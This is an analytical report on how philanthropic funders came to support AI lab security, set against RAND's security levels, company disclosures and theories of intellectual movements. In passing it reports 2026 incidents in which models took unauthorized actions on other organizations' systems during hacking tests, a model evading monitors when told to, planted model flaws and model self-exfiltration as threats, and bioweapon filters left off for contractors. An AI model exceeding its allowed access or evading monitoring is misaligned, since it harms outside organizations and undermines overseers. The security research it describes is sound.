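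He also proposes the most demanding test in any of these plans. Every three months, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. Some attacks would start with an employee's login. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. These attacks would be a far better check on security than a published framework, because they would expose defences that a company had described but not built. They would also give intelligence agencies detailed knowledge of how to break into private companies, which some companies would not welcome.

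Nevo's case for spending public money is close to the case for charitable grants, but he adds an example that does not involve theft. A foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model and leave it unused until a war. The flaw would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company would have little commercial reason to look for it.

### What a name change proves

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus more on AI's use in weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and less on issues such as bias. "Security" here meant national security. The change did not require AI companies to protect their weights or give the institute power to inspect them.

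The American centre was also a "safety" institute until June 2025. The House bill would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, while the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These names are a fair guide to the words politicians favour, but they are not evidence of demand for lab security, just as a hacking benchmark is not a defence. The names could still help a security engineer get a meeting, and a funder who wants government support has a reason to describe its work as security.

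### Which came first?

Open Philanthropy's interest in security predates all these requirements, so they cannot explain its first gift to RAND. It began looking for an expert in 2018 and made the gift in April 2023, three months before the companies' promises to the White House, five months before Anthropic's policy, and eight months before the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

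The order is different for grants that explicitly name the protection of AI systems. The earliest with a known date is Oxford's, from November 2024. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks, and the AI Act had been in force for three months, although its duties for these models had not begun. Whoever recommended the Oxford grant or issued the 2025 governance call that mentioned weight security could expect companies to need the results. Outside demand may therefore have helped turn a general interest into specific grants, but the grant descriptions don't confirm this.

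The demand was also less independent of philanthropy than it looks. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit that Christiano founded, helped Anthropic with its first policy. RAND received $32 million from Open Philanthropy before its researcher presented the SL3 standard to NIST. IAPS grew out of Rethink Priorities, which had an Open Philanthropy grant for work that included hardware security. Asher Brass Gershovich, who co-wrote IAPS's data-centre report, later led RAND's study of algorithmic insights. The two offices that IAPS had proposed wrote NIST's draft, but this may be a coincidence, since the AI Action Plan had also called for NIST to be involved.

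Grants and requirements seem to have reinforced each other. Philanthropic money helped pay for people who could describe what good security would look like, which gave companies and officials something to put in their rules. Once the rules existed, funders could identify a customer for the next standard or prototype. Most of the binding rules arrived in 2025 or later, after this process had started, and the only ones that carry a large fine became enforceable in August 2026.

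## How well AI companies are protected today

Most of what the public knows about AI companies' defences comes from the companies themselves, which hold back details that would help an attacker. Auditors have checked some of what the companies say, and a few outside specialists have published guesses.

### What Anthropic claims

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had added more than 100 security controls. Employees must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to access the model weights, and the access soon expires. Work devices run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but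 it called this limit preliminary and gave no figure for it, so outsiders can't work out how long a thief would need to copy a model.

All of this is self-reported, and so is Anthropic's overall claim to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The claim covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately, but not a state programme that singles out Anthropic. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 isn't quite equivalent to RAND's SL3, because it doesn't cover theft by employees who already have access to the systems that process the weights.

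Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because Opus 4 might help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon. A state with its own weapons scientists has little use for that help, which gave Anthropic a reason to leave states out. That reason gets weaker as models improve at things states do want, such as hacking and AI research. By April 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos, a later model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap still includes a February statement that ASL-3 protects the company's most powerful models, and that the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

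Auditors have confirmed less. Outside reviewers examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they suggested important improvements. The company also holds certificates that require audits, including one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Such a certificate is decent evidence that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but the auditors don't try to break in as a foreign intelligence service would. Anthropic hires people to simulate attacks, but its report doesn't describe how far they got.

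A later disclosure is a reason for some caution about companies' reports on their own safeguards. The ASL-3 launch also included filters to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Exploiting this gap didn't require stealing any weights, so it isn't evidence about theft, but it shows that a company can announce a safeguard and leave part of its own operation without it for eleven months.

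### What OpenAI claims

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened access to them. These claims are self-reported too. Encryption protects a stored checkpoint from someone who steals the disk. It does less against an attacker who controls the machine running the model, because the chips need the decrypted weights to run it. Confidential computing would address that, which is partly why RAND's experts cared about it so much.

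OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways the model could cause severe harm through hacking: a malicious person could use it, or it could take unauthorized actions on its own. The paper doesn't list theft of the weights as a separate danger, but OpenAI's main safeguards against misuse depend on weight security. Those safeguards are refusals, filters and monitoring, and a thief with the weights could switch off the filters and monitoring and try to train away the refusals.

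### What outsiders estimate

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart estimated in *Security* (2025) that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some were still much lower.

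The two estimates agree, but they are not very independent. Neither speaker published a method, and Ladish said conversations with RAND's authors had influenced his thinking. Both spoke before the companies' 2026 work, so their estimates are better evidence of how secure the companies were before it than of how secure they are now.

### Are the companies on track?

Ladish reasoned that the most capable states can break into almost any target if they are willing to spend enough, and that a leading AI company will be worth the expense. Such a company would therefore need SL5. Its systems are also complicated and involve many suppliers, so attackers can choose where to start. When Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter, they broke into less secure contractors first and used that access to reach others.

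Ladish's more important argument was about incentives. A company has commercial reasons to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but he thought SL5 might take five years of research and about a third of the company's budget. Suppose two rivals each have $3 billion a year and only one pays for SL5. That company has $2 billion left for everything else, so its rival can outspend it by 50%. He admitted that the one-third figure was poorly calibrated, but the problem would remain even if SL5 cost much less. He was fairly optimistic about the engineering, which needs no new science, and wanted the government to help pay for it and provide expertise.

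Thiergart added a reason to worry even if China already has equally good models. Once AI does much of the research into better AI, a few weeks' delay might decide which country leads. Each country would then have a strong incentive to sabotage the other, even with a free open-weight model available.

The best reply is that nobody could have reached SL5 by now. RAND considered it impossible in 2024, and the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The special chips and buildings it requires take years to produce. Moving faster would also slow research, as Thiergart acknowledges. She thinks that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, that their engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert, and that US security clearances take too long. A company that accepted all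 this might fall behind less careful competitors.

In 2026, Anthropic postponed its deadline for prototyping a research environment with extreme security from mid-May to the end of September so that the people involved could fix many smaller weaknesses first. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had a prototype in which it could run real work and measure the lost productivity, though it had put little effort into physical security. Fixing the smaller weaknesses first seems sensible, since a thief will use an ordinary weakness if there is one.

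However, companies can have a good reason for being late and still be unprepared. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to complete "a strong majority" of its main programme of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The reply also concerns only SL5. The standard operations of leading states fall under SL4, and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover those that target the company specifically. Reaching SL4 is also slow and costly, but nobody regarded it as impossible in 2024. On the public evidence, Ladish was right that companies were not on track to keep states out, and nothing they have published since shows that they have caught up.

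### What security cost in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Nobody stole any weights, but the companies' responses are useful evidence of how much security engineers can now ask for.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated testing environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. Astra was not involved in the earlier incident, but OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in the company's framework.

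Eleven days later, a significant number of these projects were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched.

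These pauses are stronger evidence of security's standing at OpenAI than a published commitment, because the company gave up research time. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged whether its own work met them, and decided when to resume.

In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentioned that roughly 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of an effort that began in early April, months before the company knew of any incident. It was temporary, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move alongside the training pauses that followed the incidents, so a reader could mistake it for a response to them.

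Anthropic put security ahead of other work for a few months. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training to help. The 150 engineers' assignments were temporary, and some of them worked on reliability or privacy. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year and stayed for three months, their time alone was worth about $19 million. That is nearly thirty times the $670,000 in Open Philanthropy grants that clearly concern protecting AI companies.

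Anthropic's permanent security team had also been growing. Ladish recalled that in early 2022 it consisted of him and one colleague, both part-time. By February 2024, he understood it to have a few dozen people. In May 2025, Anthropic counted 5.2% of its employees in security and "security-adjacent" roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected ASL-3 to require.

The company says its April effort reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to the systems that hold the weights. The effort also set the company's computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services check each other's identity before communicating. These ordinary security measures should make the weights harder to steal.

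### A thief outside, or a model inside?

RAND's levels describe how to protect model weights. In the incidents of 2026, the weights stayed where they were while the running model did harm elsewhere. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still run a model that breaks into another company's network.

Some defences against the theft of model weights do little to contain a misbehaving model. A cap on outgoing data can delay the theft of a huge file for months, but the instructions for an attack on another computer may be only a few thousand characters long and would get out almost at once. Background checks and trusted suppliers don't help much with a misbehaving model either. Other defences work against both threats. For example, blocking all unapproved outgoing traffic from a cluster makes it harder for a thief to send out the weights and for a model to reach the internet.

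Even these shared defences would not have prevented Anthropic's first disclosed incidents, which took place in another organization's test environment. Someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. Anthropic says its own internal security wasn't a factor, but admits that it had overlooked evaluations in its April effort, especially those run by third parties. It had relied mainly on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

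Models are getting better at breaking through individual security layers. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally, including programs that control what may leave a network. Astra beat 10 of them, while its predecessor beat one. An attacker with about a 45% chance of beating each of four independent layers would get through all four once in 23 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if the chance were 10%. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because the challenges presumably contained flaws that OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI says further layers protect its real systems. Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But in OpenAI's own tests, Astra built a working attack on the official release of a widely used, hardened browser in a total of 41 hours. It also found a way, within 12 hours, to gain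 greater control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Hardening may still stop some of Astra's attacks, but a company can't rely on it alone.

Companies also rely on software that monitors what a model does and its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade these monitors when testers told it to. The SL5 Task Force's first draft has no defences designed against misaligned models. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview for people looking for projects, still lists how a model might steal itself from a company at SL3 or SL4 as a question to work on.

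Some of the companies' 2026 security spending therefore paid for protection against their own models. Those models may have been the more urgent problem, but protecting against them would not necessarily raise a company's level on RAND's scale.

### What the grants bought, and what the companies bought

The main contribution of philanthropic money was probably the shared scale of security levels. Because RAND had defined the levels, Ladish and Thiergart could estimate where companies stood, and other people could understand and dispute their estimates. Grants also paid for courses and supported RAND while its researchers turned the levels into something an auditor could use.

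The companies paid for the controls, engineers and monitoring, and accepted the lost research time. They also did not need RAND for every idea. Anthropic traces its rule that a second person must approve access to the weights to a post it published in July 2023, ten months before RAND's final report. The man who led Anthropic's security team as it grew came from Google, not from a charity-funded course. Anthropic's prototype of an extremely secure research environment resembles what the SL5 Task Force has in mind, and Anthropic security leaders contributed to the Task Force's draft, but it is hard to tell from outside which influenced the other.

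Showing that grants made any weights safer would require knowing whether a company adopted a defence because of grant-funded work, and whether it would otherwise have done so later or not at all. The number of course graduates now working in lab security and the results of attempted break-ins would help. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule, but the evidence it gave was about getting past its biological weapons filters, not stealing weights. No theft of a leading company's unreleased weights is publicly known, but that proves little, because most state operations never become public.

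It would also help to know how many exceptions each company allows to its security controls. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and a rule requiring two people's approval protects much less if several systems are exempt. Companies have a fair reason not to publish a list of their exceptions, since it could help attackers. Anthropic removes sensitive details from its public roadmap but shows the full version to all its full-time employees. An outside auditor could read the full version too, test the defences against RAND's SL3 standard and publish only whether the company passed.

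## Competing explanations of why funders took security up

AI companies had commercial reasons to protect their models. Philanthropic funders had none, so their interest in security needs a separate explanation.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the threat became real. Few people would have bothered to steal a language model in 2018, but by 2023 the leading ones were worth stealing. If funders were responding to this change, they should have shown little interest before models became valuable and spent more on protecting weights as models became more valuable.

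Or funders may have been willing all along but had few recipients to choose from, because specialists had better offers and hardly any organization existed to protect AI companies. In that case, money should have followed soon after capable people and organizations appeared, and funders should not have passed over suitable recipients before then.

Funders may also have taken security up because they relied on intermediaries they trusted. A programme officer who can't tell a good security engineer from a bad one may still be able to judge Jason Matheny, RAND's president. RAND then made it clear to outsiders what a grant would buy. If this explanation is right, grants naming lab security should have come after RAND's work and paid for things RAND had described.

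A fourth possibility is that companies and governments created the demand. Once Anthropic had made releases depend on security and the EU had written security into law, a funder could expect somebody to use a new standard. If this explanation is right, philanthropic interest should have begun after those commitments and rules.

The least flattering explanation is that funders took up only the part of security that matched what they already believed about catastrophe. A stolen model might help a terrorist make a weapon, while a hospital's leaked records would hurt many people but not threaten civilization. If this explanation is right, grants should go mostly to protecting model weights, defending against state attackers and testing models for dangerous hacking abilities, with little or nothing for user privacy, easy-to-use security or the defences of ordinary organizations.

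Several of these could be true at once, since whatever delayed the money need not have determined where it went.

### The dates

The timeline includes the Hewlett Foundation, a large American foundation outside AI safety that paid for work on cybersecurity policy during the same years.

| Date | Event | Explanation it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Hewlett gives three universities $45M for cyber policy | Shortage |
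| 2016 | Open Philanthropy's AI plan does not list information security | Fit |
| February 2018 | Open Philanthropy begins its search for a security expert | Threat, shortage |
| 2019 | Zabel and Muehlhauser publish the argument about theft | Threat, fit |
| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA to researchers; it leaks within days | Threat |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy makes its first gift to RAND | Intermediaries |
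| July–September 2023 | Companies make promises to the White House; Anthropic publishes its policy | Demand |
| May 2024 | RAND publishes its final report on security levels | Intermediaries |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy funds two university hacking benchmarks | Fit |
| November 2024 | Oxford receives the earliest dated grant that names AI theft | Intermediaries, demand |
| Early 2025 | Open Philanthropy's $40M technical call omits lab security | Shortage, fit |
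| June 2025 | Its governance call mentions weight security | Intermediaries, demand |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving advertises for an AI information security specialist | Shortage |
| July 2026 | Hewlett announces $100M for emerging technology and security | Fit |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pledges $1B for other organizations' cyber defences | Fit |

### Which predictions survive?

The threat explanation does not fit how funders' interest in security began. Open Philanthropy was looking for an expert five years before the LLaMA leak, because its staff expected models to become worth stealing. Election security funding, by contrast, responded to an actual attack. Democracy Fund's *What We Learned from Evaluating the Impact of Our Election Security* (2022) called the 2016 presidential election a turning point because foreign hackers had tried to disrupt it. AI safety funders had no comparable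 theft to react to, and still have none that is publicly known.

The threat explanation fits later spending little better. Dated grants that clearly concern lab security fell between 2024 and 2025, while the funder's technical safety team more than tripled its giving. The growing threat probably explains companies' spending much better than philanthropists', since companies moved engineers, bought computing power for monitoring and paused training as their models became more dangerous.

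The demand explanation also fails to explain why funding began, because the promises and rules came too late to have caused it. It can explain only why later grants and funding calls became more specific.

The intermediary explanation fits the timing of the grants that name lab security, since every dated one came after RAND's final report. The two missing projects that Coefficient Giving described also match RAND's lists. But the first gift to RAND came before the report, so a clear list of defences can't have prompted it, though trust in Matheny could have. The grants that name lab security also remained tiny after RAND had made the subject much easier to understand.

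The failed search supports the shortage explanation, because a funder that didn't care would not have kept looking. However, security organizations did exist. *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (Schaffhauser, 2014) reported that the three universities would use Hewlett's money for new programmes in cybersecurity policy. Open Philanthropy gave only $225,000 to one Hewlett grantee, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

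This doesn't refute the shortage, because a policy centre couldn't have done the job advertised in 2018. But it does narrow the shortage to people who knew how to protect AI and biosecurity research from a foreign intelligence service. Open Philanthropy noticed this gap only because it had already decided which kind of security mattered.

The funder itself was also short of expertise, which helps explain why its technical call omitted lab security seven years after the search began. It is unknown whether the funder also turned down good security proposals. A list of rejected applications would settle this, but funders rarely publish those.

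### The parts of security that funders left out

Berger and Oehlsen write that the funder prioritizes the highest-stakes risks and that they often find regulation of smaller harms too restrictive. Their examples of valuable work include information security and tests of models' hacking ability, but not user privacy or usable security.

Likewise, none of the 25 Open Philanthropy grants listed earlier had the stated purpose of protecting users' privacy. The two grants to OpenMined come closest. OpenMined's techniques can protect private records, but Open Philanthropy funded them as a way to let outsiders examine AI models. Zabel and Muehlhauser had treated differential privacy similarly in 2019. It is a method of publishing statistics about a group while hiding any one person's data, but they mentioned it only as a possible way for rival AI projects to prove things to one another.

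Usable security is the study of why people ignore warnings or reuse passwords, and how to design protections they will put up with. No grant on the list mentions it. The closest work is research on how much productivity researchers at AI companies lose when they work on isolated machines.

Only one grant on the list, to Wavefront Security, clearly supports ordinary organizations' defences, and it makes up about 0.3% of the broad total. Theorem is a partial exception, because better methods of checking AI-written code could help almost anyone who uses software. The list might also omit a privacy grant that the funder made under another heading.

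One innocent explanation is that hospitals and banks can buy security from a large industry, so a funder looking for neglected work might reasonably focus elsewhere. But the industry doesn't serve everyone. When OpenAI pledged $1 billion in September 2026, it pointed out that many people defending essential services lack the money, tools and expertise of large companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (2026). The money will subsidize access to OpenAI's own models for water and electricity suppliers, local governments, banks and nonprofits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that the company will provide training and technical help. Since OpenAI sets the price of its models, the pledge could cost it well below $1 billion, but the offer is still far larger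 than the $1 million grant programme it started with.

Other funders looking at the same gaps chose different priorities. Hewlett now wants to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals. The Foresight Institute asked for privacy-enhancing cryptography in *Request for Proposals*, though it has since said it is changing the programme's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects. A funder's view of the danger therefore seems to affect which parts of security it supports.

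Of the five explanations, fit best explains where Open Philanthropy's money went. It explains the timing poorly, because the funder was already worried about catastrophe in 2015. It also doesn't explain why lab security got so little despite fitting so well. The shortage explains part of the delay, and trust in Matheny explains why the first large sum went to RAND when it did. The small amounts since then probably reflect both the shortage and the companies' ability to pay for their own security.

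### Was security ever "sidelined"?

No public evidence shows that Open Philanthropy sidelined lab security, in the sense of considering it and then pushing it aside. It left the subject out of its 2016 plan, spent at least part of 2018 and 2019 looking for an expert, and then struggled to find suitable work to fund.

The word "exclusion" is more defensible for early 2025, when the funder knew RAND's work and still left lab security off a list of 21 research areas. But by June it had named weight security in its governance call. Karnofsky's admission that the community should have emphasized security more is also evidence of neglect, but not of a decision to exclude anyone.

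Philanthropists were not neglecting security as a whole either. Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* reported a further $50 million commitment from Hewlett in February 2018, the month Open Philanthropy's search began.

Lab security gained a place in funding calls, a specialist post and several training courses, but the grants that name it are small. It would therefore be just as misleading to say that security engineering went from neglected to richly funded. Any large shift of philanthropic money must be in the gifts to RAND or in unpublished grants.

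### A theory of intellectual movements

Sociologists have tried to explain more generally how new ideas win resources. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) define these movements as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. They also propose that it is more likely to succeed if it can get money, jobs and other resources, if it has places where members can meet and recruit newcomers, and if members frame their ideas in terms that matter to the people they want to persuade.

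The last proposition fits very well. The risk that a terrorist could steal a model excited a funder of catastrophic-risk work in a way that advice to patch company servers would not have. The meeting places also existed early. Staff from OpenAI, MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology commented on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, as did Ladish. By the end of 2019 there was a Facebook group for people in effective altruism who were considering security careers. The bootcamps and fellowships came years later, so they look more like results of the movement's success than causes of it.

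The proposition about resources fits this case less well. Frickel and Gross expect jobs to help a movement, but security specialists had so many good jobs elsewhere that they had little reason to join this movement.

Lab security fits the theory least well on the definition of a movement, because it met little resistance within AI safety. Some researchers objected to restricting model weights, but hardly anyone argued that companies should leave their servers unprotected. The security mindset was much more contentious, as Pope's criticism showed, so it looks more like one of Frickel and Gross's movements than lab security does. In the usual account, dissatisfied scholars also have to persuade whoever controls the money, whereas Karnofsky and Muehlhauser were working for the main funder when they made their complaint.

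Muehlhauser also knew the theory. In 2014, years before he recommended most of the RAND gifts, he interviewed Scott Frickel, one of its inventors, for MIRI's website. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel compared the theory to a recipe for changing a field, though one still under development. Muehlhauser then went to Open Philanthropy and studied how philanthropists had built up young fields. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that the obvious methods, including fellowships, courses, research centres and calls for proposals, often work. Open Philanthropy later used several of these for security. The case may therefore match the theory, where it does, because a participant already knew the theory.

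*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post by a philosopher of social science on the blog Understanding Society, makes a different criticism, that the theory lists favourable conditions but explains little about the mechanisms that connect them to success. The mechanism matters here because "access to resources" could mean winning over hundreds of independent donors or persuading a few programme officers at Open Philanthropy, and the second can happen much faster and with less public argument.

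### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon developed another theory in a 1984 book about how issues get onto governments' agendas. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe its three "streams" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains the issues competing for attention, the policy stream contains ideas for dealing with them, and the political stream consists of political conditions, such as the national mood. Occasionally there is a short period, called a "policy window", when someone can join the three streams. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time and money in joining them.

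Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. According to the theory, officials' attention can jump to another problem before anyone has worked out a solution from scratch, so solutions may have to exist beforehand (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

Bioethics is a good example, though Muehlhauser didn't describe it in Kingdon's terms. Around 1970, the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations helped pay for the first bioethics centres. When government commissions and court cases took up medical ethics over the next two decades, the bioethicists had answers ready and doctors mostly did not. The bioethicists gained a lasting influence on the law and what medical students learn.

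The second half of 2023 looks like a policy window for AI security. LLaMA's leak had illustrated the problem, RAND was working on solutions, and the White House wanted commitments from companies. Matheny, who argued for regulation in the Washington Post while running RAND, fits the role of policy entrepreneur well. The theory can also explain why a standard for SL3 might spread before one for SL5. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are technically viable and easy to implement. Companies could introduce RAND's SL3 controls within a year, while SL5 needs chips that nobody makes yet.

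Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window to explain how governments take up issues, but Open Philanthropy is a private funder. It doesn't face elections or need a favourable national mood, so it could have paid for a study of model theft in 2019. A policy window might explain Biden's executive order, but not the gift to RAND six months earlier.

The streams are also supposed to be largely independent. In this case, Open Philanthropy's staff helped publicize the problem, paid people who worked on solutions, and supported an institution whose president lobbied for regulation. The window also doesn't seem to have closed. Trump revoked Biden's order, but his own plan called for data-centre security standards.

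One could rescue the theory by saying that the window stayed open or that a second one opened. But if "window" just means the period in which money arrived, it doesn't explain why the money arrived then. Kingdon's metaphors often have this problem. DeLeo and colleagues quote an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same words without agreeing on what they mean.

### Hewlett's decade of cyber policy

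Hewlett set out to build a whole field. Its Cyber Initiative spent $163.6 million from 2014 to 2023, including 344 grants averaging about $456,000, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). Each of the three universities that shared the $45 million received more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy is known to have given for work that clearly concerns lab security.

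The Hewlett Foundation's staff had noticed that companies and governments spent heavily on cybersecurity but gave too little thought to policy, and that few people understood both technology and government. The foundation therefore funded university programmes, think tanks and training for journalists. It chose the broad term "cyber policy" to cover privacy, surveillance, encryption and internet governance as well as computer security. Hewlett saw the problem differently from Open Philanthropy, and funded one of the subjects that Open Philanthropy left out.

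The Hewlett Foundation mostly judged success by the state of the field. After two years of grants, when there were few visible results to measure, it reported on its network-building work, relying partly on interviews with more than 30 experts (Hewlett Foundation, 2018). For the final evaluation, consultants reviewed documents and survey data and interviewed staff, grantees and other funders. They found more students, more capable think tanks and better-informed journalists, but demand for cyber policy graduates was still low, and technical and policy experts remained divided.

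Because Hewlett was funding policy work, the main questions understandably did not include whether anyone's systems had become harder to attack. The initiative could therefore meet its own goals without making anyone more secure. Many of the interviewees also had a stake in the result because Hewlett had paid them.

In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation asked whether its grants had created a surge of interest in cybersecurity or merely benefited from one, and answered that they had done both. It was unsure how much credit to take. A decade of major hacks would have drawn people to the subject anyway. It is similarly unclear how much credit Open Philanthropy deserves, since it funded security while AI was becoming one of the world's most valuable industries.

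The Hewlett Foundation had planned from the beginning to leave and helped grantees prepare. Informing Change expected the university programmes to survive but couldn't tell whether the think tanks had enough money. Some interviewees thought that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders, who saw no need to contribute. Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce a similar risk by helping its grantees find other donors. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another funder can in effect let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving.

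Hewlett returned after little more than two years, announcing $10 million in exploratory grants in February 2026 and, in July, an initiative that aims to give $100 million through 2031. Eli Sugarman, who once directed the Cyber Initiative, is leading the start-up phase. The new programme covers AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, so Hewlett's return doesn't prove that the field it built had failed. According to the Hewlett Foundation (2026), the priorities are protecting critical infrastructure, reducing the vulnerabilities that new technologies create, and supporting rules for those technologies. None is specifically about protecting AI companies' weights, so lab security may still depend on the funders who already support it.

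### What one case can show

Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies aren't designed to produce general knowledge, because they describe one instance in detail. People also noticed this case because security succeeded, so trusted intermediaries and a frightening story might look essential when other disciplines may have had both and received no funding. Hewlett's own record is a reason to be wary of copying a success. *Combatting Digital Disinformation*, an evaluation of Hewlett's work on disinformation, did not support the assumption that building a single field was possible and desirable.

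The timeline is also incomplete because ten of the 25 grants have no known date, including the one for developing security talent in Israel. If Open Philanthropy made that grant before April 2023, its spending on lab security began before its first gift to RAND, and the explanation based on intermediaries would be weaker. Grant descriptions include only the reasons a funder is willing to publish, so they may leave out a conversation that mattered more.

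The most informative comparison may be between specialties within the security profession. Specialists in usable security and privacy can also earn high salaries at technology companies, and Open Philanthropy's staff presumably found their work just as hard to judge. Yet the funder named lab security in its plans and did not name these fields. Pay and the difficulty of judging experts can't account for that difference, so the funder's view of which harms counted probably explains much of it. Interviewing the programme officers who read security proposals between 2018 and 2023 would test this explanation better than gathering more evidence about dates.
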